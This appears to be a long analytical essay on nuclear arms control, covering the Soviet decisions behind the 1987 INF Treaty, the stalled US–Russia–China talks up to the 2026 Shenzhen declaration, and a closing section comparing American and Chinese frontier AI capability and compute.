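In the early 1980s senior officers argued for at least one other plan, a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the effort that had produced Soviet thermonuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, later described a proposal to merge research centres and put the best scientists to work on microelectronics. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the economy was growing quickly during the earlier effort, and that a stagnant one could not have paid for another.

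### Did NATO's missiles force the change?

The zero option would not have been much of a trade without the Western deployments, because in 1981 the United States had nothing in place to remove. Once the Pershing IIs were in West Germany, Soviet leaders had something to gain from their removal, because they believed the missiles could destroy their command centres with very little warning. Jack Matlock, a senior American diplomat, thought the missiles lacked the range and accuracy for this, but he could not convince Moscow. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed these weapons, despite strong opposition to including shorter-range missiles.

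But the first effect of the deployments was to end the talks. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington at the time, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired", since Moscow dug in for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals. The missiles had been in place for more than a year when Gorbachev took over, and they had produced no concessions. They probably made a trade possible, but something else had to make Moscow want it.

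The deployments also can't explain the whole deal. No American Pershings or ground-launched cruise missiles were based in Asia, so Moscow didn't need to give up its Asian SS-20s to remove a matching threat there. The new American missiles had a much longer range than the Oka, whose nearest Western counterpart was West Germany's older Pershing IA. Gorbachev told the Politburo in July 1987 that including the Oka would "deliver a blow" to the Pershings based in West Germany.

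### Why 1987?

Soviet decline explains why the treaty came in the 1980s better than why it came in 1987. The Politburo had been discussing the country's falling relative power since at least 1980, yet it still walked out of the INF talks in 1983. Brooks and Wohlforth say some delay is natural, because leaders need several years of bad figures to recognise a trend and will try familiar remedies first. That is reasonable, but they also describe Gorbachev as trying familiar remedies in 1985–87, when he planned to increase military spending and approved an escalation of the war in Afghanistan. They date his radical turn to 1988, when it had become clear that his economic programme was failing, but he had already signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

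Defenders of the economic explanation can point to Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo on 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, that a new round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet capabilities and that "we will lose it". So the economy was on his mind when he began to make concessions, even if the worst economic figures came later.

The decision to untie the package in February 1987 had a more immediate cause. On 25 February, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum. A group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, had recently visited Moscow and told Akhromeyev that linking the issues would prevent any progress. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that right-wing officials were in control in Washington. He thought Moscow had to make a major offer soon if it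 wanted any treaty before Reagan left office. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, which would damage its image in Europe unless it had something better to announce. He said little about Soviet security. The Politburo agreed to untie the package the next day.

The treaty's timing depended a good deal on American politics, as it had in 1972. Gorbachev's main goal was a treaty halving strategic weapons, and he treated INF as a step towards it.

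### Why accept such unequal cuts?

The treaty did not save much money, because the Soviet Union had already built the missiles and destroying the Oka was expensive. The economic argument has to be about indirect benefits, such as avoiding the next round of the arms race or improving relations with the West. Igor Belousov, who ran the Soviet military-industrial commission after 1988, said of the later START negotiations that the country could accept a two-to-one disadvantage or worse, given the state of its economy. Under the INF Treaty, slightly more than two Soviet missiles were destroyed for each American one.

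The deal was also less unequal than the missile counts suggest, because the American missiles could reach Soviet territory while the Soviet ones could not reach the United States. Nixon and Kissinger attacked the treaty for removing nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving a large Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Akhromeyev had seen the same advantage in the abolition plan. A Soviet general could therefore have supported removing medium-range missiles from Europe for military reasons, without believing in new thinking.

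The Oka is harder to explain this way. The Soviet military valued it highly, had only just deployed it, and fought to keep it. Its tested range was 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. For years, giving it up looked like an unnecessary concession to Washington, and critics in Moscow called it treason. But Savranskaya and Blanton found a paper prepared for a high-level Soviet meeting on 16 October 1987 that gave a modified version a range of up to 600 kilometres and recommended keeping this from the Americans. If the paper was right, Shultz had a better case for including the Oka than he knew, and Gorbachev's concession was smaller than his critics claimed, though it was still a concession and his own defence ministry opposed it.

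Many observers did not expect such a treaty. In November 1987 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that protected existing Soviet advantages. Two weeks later Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 957 Soviet shorter-range missiles in exchange for 169 American ones. Gates knew about Soviet economic problems but expected them to lead to a pause before a new build-up. Even a well-informed analyst failed to predict Moscow's decision from evidence of Soviet decline.

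### Why let inspectors in?

The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections is the best evidence that Gorbachev's ideas mattered. If Coe and Vaynman are right that countries refuse inspectors because inspectors reveal weaknesses, a declining country should be more secretive, since it has more weaknesses to hide. Decline could have made Moscow willing to concede more for an agreement, but it also gave Moscow more to lose from inspections.

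Gorbachev lowered it by deciding that the danger was small. In January 1986 his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev was taking a risk that was no risk, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". A government that believes this has little to fear from foreigners counting its missiles. In the spring of 1987 Gorbachev offered Shultz more intrusive checks than Washington was prepared to accept. (Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the original "anytime, anywhere" proposal to the Soviets in one passage and appear to attribute it to the Americans in another.)

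Some evidence points the other way. At the Washington summit, Akhromeyev offered inspections to count the bombs on each heavy bomber under a future strategic treaty, and Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." An old-school marshal could evidently accept inspectors too, though he was also carrying out Gorbachev's policy. Soviet openness had limits, as the paper on the Oka's range shows.

### What would another Soviet leader have accepted?

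If decline left Moscow with no real choice, Gorbachev's conservative colleagues should have supported much the same treaty. Some of the evidence suggests they would have. Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, two of the more conservative members of the Politburo, argued for greater concessions on INF at the October 1986 meeting. In February 1987 every member present spoke in favour of untying the package, including Ligachev and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when the Soviet delegation walked out, made the formal proposal. Dmitry Yazov, who replaced Sokolov and later joined the coup against Gorbachev, said in retirement that the Soviet Union absolutely had to get out of the Cold War.

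This unanimity is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably settled the matter privately before the February meeting, and few Soviet officials wanted to contradict the general secretary in public. Ligachev and Sokolov both criticised the treaty later.

Gorbachev did not trust his colleagues to accept the decision on the Oka. He kept Akhromeyev out of the part of the April meeting where he and Shultz discussed it. When he reported to the Politburo two days later, he called the conversation good but empty and did not mention the concession. Sokolov found out and called it a "state crime". In late May, a young West German named Mathias Rust flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and other opponents of the treaty. Officers who kept complaining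 faced threats of party discipline. Savranskaya and Blanton report that the military gave in only after six months of pressure.

Another Soviet leader in 1987 would probably have wanted an INF agreement, and might have accepted zero intermediate-range missiles in Europe. It is much less likely that he would have given up the Oka over the army's objections, and we can't be sure he would have accepted the inspectors. Historians still have no access to the General Staff's archives, and the memoirs come from men explaining the Soviet collapse to readers who blamed them for it.

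Brooks and Wohlforth allow for this conclusion. They claim to explain why Moscow retreated from the Cold War, but say that ideas may turn out to matter a great deal for more detailed decisions. The INF Treaty was a set of such decisions.

### Was decline a change in the structure?

A defender of Waltz could say that the structure of world politics was changing between 1983 and 1987, because Soviet power was falling relative to American power. Brooks and Wohlforth's argument could support this view. But if polarity is the number of great powers, the number was still two when Gorbachev signed the treaty. In a later article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century*, Brooks and Wohlforth call polarity "too blunt an instrument" for tracking change from one system to another, and give the end of the Cold War as an example.

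Some American officials already doubted that the Soviet Union was the equal of the United States in anything but weapons. In January 1986 Shultz told his staff that only nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles made the Soviet Union a superpower. By CIA estimates, the Soviet economy had never exceeded 57 percent of the size of the American one.

If we accept decline as a structural cause, the claim that two powers can reach agreements becomes a claim that a power losing ground will settle. This does not fit SALT I, which the Soviet Union signed when it was gaining ground and had just caught up in missile launchers. If both rising and declining powers sign treaties, the theory needs a fuller account of when they do. Declining powers have also started wars to stop rivals from overtaking them, and many scholars have tried to explain why. Richard Ned Lebow, in *The long peace, the end of the cold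 war* (1994), criticised realists for explaining the Soviet retreat only after it had happened, and argued that international structure does not determine what states do.

According to the relative-gains argument, each side in a two-power rivalry feels the other's gains as its own losses, so Moscow should have resisted an unequal treaty even more strongly as it fell behind. Gorbachev could accept one partly because he had stopped measuring security by comparing missile totals. He knew that others still did, and in July 1987 he defended the unequal cuts to the Politburo as a necessary concession for clearing Europe of nuclear weapons.

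Bipolarity still helps explain why the treaty had only two parties. The United States and the Soviet Union owned almost all the missiles in question, and each would keep enough strategic weapons to deter everyone else. Even so, Kohl made his separate promise on the West German Pershing IAs only in August 1987, after Reagan privately pleaded with him.

British and French missiles are a better test of what bipolarity can explain. They were among the main obstacles to a deal in 1983, and Britain and France were improving them when Moscow agreed at Reykjavik to leave them out. Waltz's argument implies that two superpowers could ignore such small forces, but it can't explain why Soviet leaders insisted on counting them in 1983 and stopped three years later.

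## Why nuclear talks that include China have stalled

Washington and Moscow could agree on limits without China in 1972 and 1987 because its nuclear force was tiny next to theirs. China now has the world's third-largest arsenal. Since 2019 the United States has tried several times to bring China into talks on limits, without success, and the United States and Russia no longer have any binding limits. If arms control worked because only two powers mattered, China's rise is the obvious explanation for the failure. Washington and Moscow have also fallen out over matters that had little to do with China, so we can check how much of it China's rise explains.

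### Why three countries can't all match the other two

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. Suppose American planners fear that Russia and China might act together, and want at least as many warheads as both combined. Suppose Russian planners want the same against the United States and China. Then

*a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*

Adding the two inequalities gives *a* + *b* ≥ *a* + *b* + 2*c*, which is possible only if *c* ≤ 0. So both governments can have what they want only if China has no warheads.

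If the United States and Russia each had 1,550 warheads and China had 600, the United States would need 2,150 to match the other two combined. Russia would then need 2,750 to match the United States and China, the United States would need 3,350 to match Russia and China, and the increases would continue without end.

Even if Russia wants only to match the United States (*b* ≥ *a*), while the United States wants to match Russia and China together (*a* ≥ *b* + *c*), *c* must still be zero. Some Russians want more. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who ran the treaty department of the Russian defence ministry, told Newsweek that Russia has to deter Britain and France as well as the United States (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). If Britain and France have *d* warheads between them and Russia wants *b* ≥ *a* + *d*, then *c* + *d* must be zero or less, which is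 impossible because China, Britain and France all have warheads.

The 1,550 and the 600 are different kinds of number. The first was the cap on deployed long-range warheads in New START, the last US–Russian treaty, while the second is roughly China's whole stockpile. How large China looks depends on what one counts:

| What one counts | United States and Russia, each | China | China's share of one rival's total |
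|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range warheads | 1,550 (treaty cap) | 24 | 1.5% |
| All warheads | More than 5,000 | More than 600 | About 12% |
| Treaty cap against whole stockpile | 1,550 | 600 | 39% |

The Chinese figure of 24 comes from Rust (2025), *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the totals come from Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles in peacetime, so it had almost no warheads under New START's counting rules, as the Chinese arms control scholar Wu Riqiang (2019) pointed out. On that count, the race in the example would move by 24 warheads at a time, and Washington could ignore it. But a country can load stored warheads onto missiles, so American planners worry about the larger figures. Lindsay Wu (2024), in *Arms Uncontrolled*,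 a Hoover Institution paper, warns that Chinese and Russian forces together could easily outnumber those of the United States and its allies. She adds that American doctrine based on parity developed during the bipolar Cold War.

The contradiction disappears if each government wants only enough weapons to retaliate. Suppose a country must be able to hit each rival with 400 warheads, McNamara's figure, and that a third of its force would survive an attack and reach its targets. Then a country with 1,550 warheads could deliver about 517, enough to retaliate against one rival but not two. It would need 2,400 to retaliate against both at once, and all three countries could have that many. Adding a third country therefore raises the number each needs without making agreement impossible. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not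 need to outnumber its competitors' combined forces to deter them.

### How the last two-party limits ended

The INF Treaty collapsed in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after a long dispute with Russia. In 2014 the United States had accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range that the treaty banned. Russia replied that the missile flew less than 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not check either complaint.

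China was part of the American case for leaving the INF Treaty. It had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned ranges, and Trump complained in 2018 that the United States was the only one of the three countries keeping to the rules. This fits Waltz's reasoning, which leads us to expect one of the original two powers to leave a limit that a third doesn't have to observe. But Washington would have found it harder to leave if Russia had kept to the treaty, so we can't tell whether China alone would have been reason enough.

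New START lasted longer. Besides the cap on warheads, the 2010 treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2021 Biden and Putin extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it permitted, without involving China. Two years later, while fighting in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the numerical limits.

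In 2025 Putin offered to keep respecting those limits after the treaty expired. According to Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, Trump turned this down and made no attempt to negotiate a successor (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The treaty expired in February 2026, and no binding agreement now caps either country's long-range forces.

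### Attempts to bring China in

China has long avoided such talks. It refused the Soviet proposal for a five-power conference in 1971, and gave a similar answer when Trump raised three-way arms control with the Chinese vice premier, Liu He, during trade talks in April 2019. That month Trump's secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, told the Senate that the administration wanted China to join New START. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that China would not take part in any negotiation for a three-way disarmament agreement.

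Wu Riqiang called the American idea odd and quoted another analyst, Gregory Kulacki, who said it would "open the door to deep US nuclear cuts (or large Chinese increases)". Equal limits would have allowed China to multiply its deployed warheads many times over, while unequal limits would have required China to accept permanent inferiority in writing.

In 2020 Washington tied the extension of New START to Chinese participation. When American and Russian officials met in Vienna that June, the Americans drew attention to China's empty seats. Two weeks later Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would be happy to join "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen (BusinessMirror, 2020). He estimated that the American arsenal was about 20 times the size of China's, according to the South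 China Morning Post, though Wu's figures for 2019, 3,800 warheads against 290, give a ratio of 13. By October Washington had stopped insisting that China join at once, but it still could not agree with Moscow on even a one-year extension.

According to Wu's *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Kissinger attached on-site inspections to the more ambitious SALT options because he expected Moscow to refuse them, which would leave the modest option he preferred. A demand that China join could serve a similar purpose for officials who wanted New START to lapse. We can only guess whether it did until the internal records are public, and Trump's own interest in nuclear talks seems to be real. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, says he has wanted to be an arms control negotiator since the 1980s.

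The Biden administration tried a smaller format, and American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 to discuss arms control. The American delegation asked for more openness about China's arsenal and for steps to reduce the risk of war. According to Rust, the Americans wanted to manage competition, while the Chinese wanted broader cooperation between the two countries. China suspended the talks in July 2024, before a second round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of international conferences, but these meetings were about an American accusation that China had resumed nuclear testing.

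### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about 80 minutes. In a joint declaration, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contained no limits, no timetable and no mention of treaty negotiations, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Trump also said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing.

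Kimball found the nuclear passage useful but insufficient. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in January 2022, declaring their wish to work towards a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no limits. Before the summit, Gottemoeller had suggested that the leaders could commit in principle to disarmament talks, without ceilings or deadlines, but they did not.

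Xi may have softened his position slightly. His published remarks called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons, as Chinese statements have done since 1964. But they did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries. However, he may have left the demand out only because these were welcoming remarks. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China still wanted something in return, and that it would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own.

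If Trump reported this accurately, China had reduced its demand. In 2020 Fu Cong had asked the United States to come down to the Chinese level. A cut of 2,000 would leave it with more than 3,000 warheads, about five times China's total. But Trump often speaks loosely about numbers, and no Chinese official has confirmed the offer.

The parts of the declaration on other subjects fit Bull and Cameron's idea that leading powers find it easiest to agree on rules for everybody else. The three leaders promised to discuss how to stop nuclear weapons spreading to other countries, and defended the immunity of state officials from international courts. Xi described the three countries as the main victors of the Second World War and said they had a duty to protect the order that followed it. In 1963 China called the test ban a "big fraud" meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly, but in 2026 Xi hosted a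 similar gathering of leading powers.

But agreeing to talk about proliferation is easier than acting against it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Russia and China have become much less willing to pressure Iran and North Korea, and that Russia buys weapons from both. Joint dominance requires the leading powers to see the same newcomers as a danger, and they no longer do.

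### What the three governments want

The fullest statement of the Chinese position is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. In it the Chinese government promises never to use nuclear weapons first and claims to keep its forces at the minimum that national security requires. It argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should continue to make drastic cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says all the nuclear-weapon states should join the talks when conditions are ripe, but does not give a number at which they would be ripe.

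The Chinese government also defends its secrecy. It argues that being open about intentions matters more than being open about weapons, that its no-first-use promise is the most practical form of openness, and that each country should decide for itself what to reveal. The white paper reaffirms the promise without conditions, although the Quincy Institute claims that China has departed from it. Outsiders can't check such a promise, so American officials keep asking about warheads.

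Washington and Beijing also disagree about whether better relations or safeguards should come first. American officials want safeguards so that the two countries can compete without going to war by accident. In its white paper, the Chinese government calls it hypocritical to provoke a crisis and then ask for help in managing it. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust 2025) explains that Beijing prefers to improve the relationship so that crises don't occur. Chinese officials may think a hotline would make it safer for the United States to pressure China over Taiwan.

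Wu thinks these attitudes have a longer history. In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) writes that arms control theory based on the US–Soviet experience does not describe a weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship. China's tradition puts building up its forces ahead of reassuring others and relies heavily on secrecy. He expects this tradition to come under strain as the arsenal grows, because a country whose forces could clearly survive an attack has less to hide and more reason to worry about how others will react. In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) argues that China's approach should now evolve and that the United States can help.

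Russia has its own reasons to dislike a three-way treaty. Buzhinsky called New START ideal and said that arms control should be "an agreement between equals", which China is not yet. Russia also does not aim its deterrent at China, so a limit on Chinese forces would do little for Russia. If China has to join, he wants Britain, France, India and Pakistan included too. He added that Russia could hardly let Britain inspect its entire arsenal in exchange for inspecting a few British submarines.

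American officials worry about having to fight Russia and China at once, which the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy calls the "simultaneity problem". Since Russia and China are not deterring each other, they could in theory use all their weapons against the United States. A treaty with Russia alone would limit American forces to a level that looked less adequate each year as China built more weapons. This concern led Washington to let New START lapse, but that also freed Russia to build more.

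### Did the third party cause the failure?

If the number of parties were the main problem, talks between any two of the three should have gone better. The record since 2019 does not support this:

| Setback | Countries in the talks or treaty | Arsenals | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the INF Treaty, 2019 | United States, Russia | Comparable | Alleged Russian violation, and China's missiles |
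| US push for three-way talks, 2020 | All three invited | Unequal | China's refusal |
| End of the US–Russian strategic stability dialogue, 2022 | United States, Russia | Comparable | Invasion of Ukraine |
| Suspension of New START, 2023 | United States, Russia | Comparable | War in Ukraine |
| Suspension of US–China talks, 2024 | United States, China | Unequal | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| Expiry of New START, 2026 | United States, Russia | Comparable | US wish to include China |

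The setbacks of 2022, 2023 and 2024 could have happened with only two nuclear powers. The United States broke off its dialogue with Russia after three meetings because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Russia suspended New START during the same war. The two countries had comparable arsenals, an agreed system of inspections, and half a century of experience with arms control. So having only two parties with comparable arsenals was not enough to keep their talks going, just as it had not been enough to save SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

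China's build-up mattered most at the end. Russia was willing to keep the old limits for a while and the United States was not, and Rubio's stated reason was China. This again fits Waltz's reasoning, but only if China's arsenal is large enough to make the two-party ceiling unsafe. Wu's figure for 2019 and the 620 warheads that Outlook India gives in *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) imply that China has added about 47 warheads a year. Its whole stockpile would take some 20 years to reach 1,550 at that rate, or about nine years at 100 a year. Either way, the United States could have accepted Putin's offer for a year or two without much danger from China. Concern about China therefore better explains why Washington didn't want a new ten-year treaty with Russia alone than why it refused a short extension.

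A defender of Waltz could also object that the world is no longer bipolar in the way it was, and that Russia, whose economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, now counts as a great power only because of its nuclear weapons. By Waltz's measure, the two leading powers today may be the United States and China. If so, the talks of November 2023 were between the two leading powers, yet they ended after one meeting. Bipolarity helps arms control less when the country with the second-largest economy has a much smaller nuclear force than the country with the largest.

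Unequal arsenals are the best explanation for China's refusal to discuss limits. The Soviet Union rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964, when it was behind, and signed a freeze in 1972, after it had caught up. China is still behind and gives much the same explanation for its refusal. But unequal forces don't rule out a treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American battleship tonnage in exchange for a freeze on American bases in the western Pacific. The United States has so far offered China nothing comparable for accepting a lower limit.

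The difference in size also can't explain why China is wary of hotlines and launch notices, which don't depend on how many weapons a country has. Secrecy explains this better, because a small force survives by being hard to find, and China hides its missiles or keeps them moving. Wu argued in 2019 that the kind of on-site inspections the United States and Russia used would undermine China's deterrent. This is the trade-off between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

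But in the same article, Wu attributed much of China's secrecy to political and cultural tradition, and said that the country could be far more open without endangering its security. Publishing the number of warheads, for example, would not show anyone where the missiles are, whereas letting inspectors visit mobile missile units might. If he is right, China could safely give the United States part of what it asked for in 2023, and its refusal had more to do with habit or politics than with security.

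China cited Taiwan when it suspended the talks, but that was probably not its only reason. The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) reports that the 2023 meeting had made little progress and describes a "more fundamental aversion" in Beijing to nuclear arms control with Washington. By November 2026 Trump and Xi had met three times in a year, and Trump had told Xi, according to Chinese state media, that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. Relations were better than in 2024, but China still had not offered talks on limits.

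Governments can also keep talking through a crisis when they want an agreement badly enough. Brezhnev received Nixon in May 1972, two weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. Ukraine and Taiwan matter more to Moscow and Beijing than Vietnam did to Brezhnev, but the comparison suggests the disputes over them ended talks partly because nobody needed the talks to succeed.

### Missile defence and a small arsenal

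American missile defence has hurt talks with both Russia and China, but it matters more to China because its force is smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American first strike would destroy 90 percent of a rival's warheads, and that the United States then fires 100 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of stopping one warhead:

| Rival's warheads before the attack | Left to retaliate | Expected to arrive without a defence | Expected to arrive with it |
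|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 60 | About 10 |
| 1,200 | 120 | 120 | 50 |
| 1,550 | 155 | 155 | 85 |

The defence removes more than four-fifths of the smaller country's retaliation and less than half of the larger one's. If the smaller country doubles its arsenal from 600 to 1,200 warheads, five times as many get through. This is McNamara's action-reaction argument applied to China.

The Chinese government makes this case in the white paper, accusing "a certain country", meaning the United States, of leaving the ABM and INF treaties and seeking absolute security through Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. It also objects to new American intermediate-range missiles in Asia, which the INF Treaty would have banned. Rust notes that Chinese analysts have long named American missile defence as one of the main reasons for their country's build-up. These statements do not prove China's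 motive, because a government that wants more weapons has reason to blame its rival. China would probably also want more warheads to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

Washington has refused for many years to discuss limits on missile defence. Wu doubts that anyone can revive the ABM Treaty, but argues that the three countries need some understanding that covers both offence and defence. China has fewer offensive weapons to trade than the Soviet Union had when Nixon linked limits on offence and defence in 1971, so a similar bargain is less attractive to Washington. But the United States and Russia signed New START eight years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, so disagreement about defences doesn't always prevent limits on missiles. Russia could accept those limits more easily because it had enough missiles to overwhelm any defence then in prospect.

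### What the three could agree on now

An agreement on launch notices is the closest to reach. Before firing certain missiles or space rockets, a country warns the others so that they don't mistake a test for an attack. The United States and Russia have such an agreement, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China do not. China has rejected calls to sign one but gave other countries notice before tests in 2024 and 2026. (ECFR describes both missiles as submarine-launched, while the Chinese government calls the 2024 one an intercontinental missile and mentions no submarine.) Beijing dislikes that an agreement would turn this voluntary practice into an obligation. In the white paper, the government insists that no risk-reduction measure suits every nuclear country.

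China could also set up a nuclear risk-reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow, which operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure Russian leaders that the alert of US forces was not aimed at them. Xi's proposal for a crisis-communication mechanism suggests that he might accept something similar. Neither step would reduce the number of weapons, but both could be taken without equal arsenals, inspectors or a settlement over Taiwan.

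China's preferred proposal is a treaty in which the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It sent the other four a draft in 1994 and has repeated the idea since. China and Russia have had such an understanding since 1994. Critics call the promise unenforceable, and American allies in Asia and Europe rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack. Wu and Rust would begin with an American statement that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, which Rust considers a fact anyway. The statement would not require the United States to give up any weapons, but Japan and other allies might read it as a sign that Washington would not risk its own cities for them, as West Europeans feared in the 1970s.

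Kimball proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze their long-range missiles and bombers and add no warheads to them. Beijing is likely to object because this would stop its build-up and leave China well behind the United States and Russia, just as a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind the United States.

A shared ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers would avoid that problem, because 700 was the New START limit and China is well below it. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by ECFR, thinks China probably would not exceed it even if it loaded every launcher it has. All three governments could therefore accept the same number without cutting much, and China would not have to sign a treaty that made it inferior. The Quincy Institute similarly suggests equal caps on particular warheads and delivery systems.

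A ceiling that China can easily accept would barely restrain it. Equal ceilings would also allow Russia and China up to 1,400 launchers between them and the United States 700, so Washington would have to give up on matching both. Like the Interim Agreement, the ceiling would not cover warheads. A voluntary version would have no inspections, and ECFR warns that it could become unstable without them. Satellites could count China's new missile silos but could not reliably show which ones held missiles, and China's mobile launchers would be even harder to count.

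## Whether frontier AI is a field of two powers

Frontier AI may not be a field of two powers, though many people assume that China is close behind the United States and that no other country matters. If the United States is far enough ahead, the field has one leader. A similar gap is part of why nuclear talks with China have stalled, since its arsenal is still much smaller than the American one. If many countries can get capable AI, an agreement between two governments would leave out much of the field.

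### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by counting the months between the release of the best Chinese model and that of the first American model that scored as well. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

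Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found something similar for hacking. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did as well on short tasks as American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

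CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier and that the gap was widening. The Decoder, a news site, suspects that CAISI has a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same.

Other estimates of the gap are very small. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), reported that the gap "has effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

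### Why the estimates differ

A percentage gap in scores is a poor measure of how long a country would need to catch up. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159. GPT-4 is only 21 percent behind, though it is three years older.

The choice of test also matters a great deal. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them got everything working. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. It describes the two as practically equal in ability, but a task that most models complete can't show which of them is best.

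UK AISI and CAISI tested the same model, Kimi K3, on harder tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never took full control of a target in 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results are preliminary and come from a few tests, and China may be further behind in hacking than in most other areas.

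Even on one index, the gap in months depends on how it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. The best American score had been rising by about 1.1 points a month since August, and at that pace Moonshot would have needed about seven months to reach 159.4.

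Release dates probably understate the American lead too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Computing power, money and people

The American lead is much larger in compute, the amount of calculation that a country's AI chips can do. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's frontier AI compute, China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and everyone else 5 percent. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, probably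 more than all of China has.

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. IFP expects an advantage of that size to put the American developers about 13 months ahead in capability. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling would add a little over three months, so even a large lead in compute produces a modest lead in capability.

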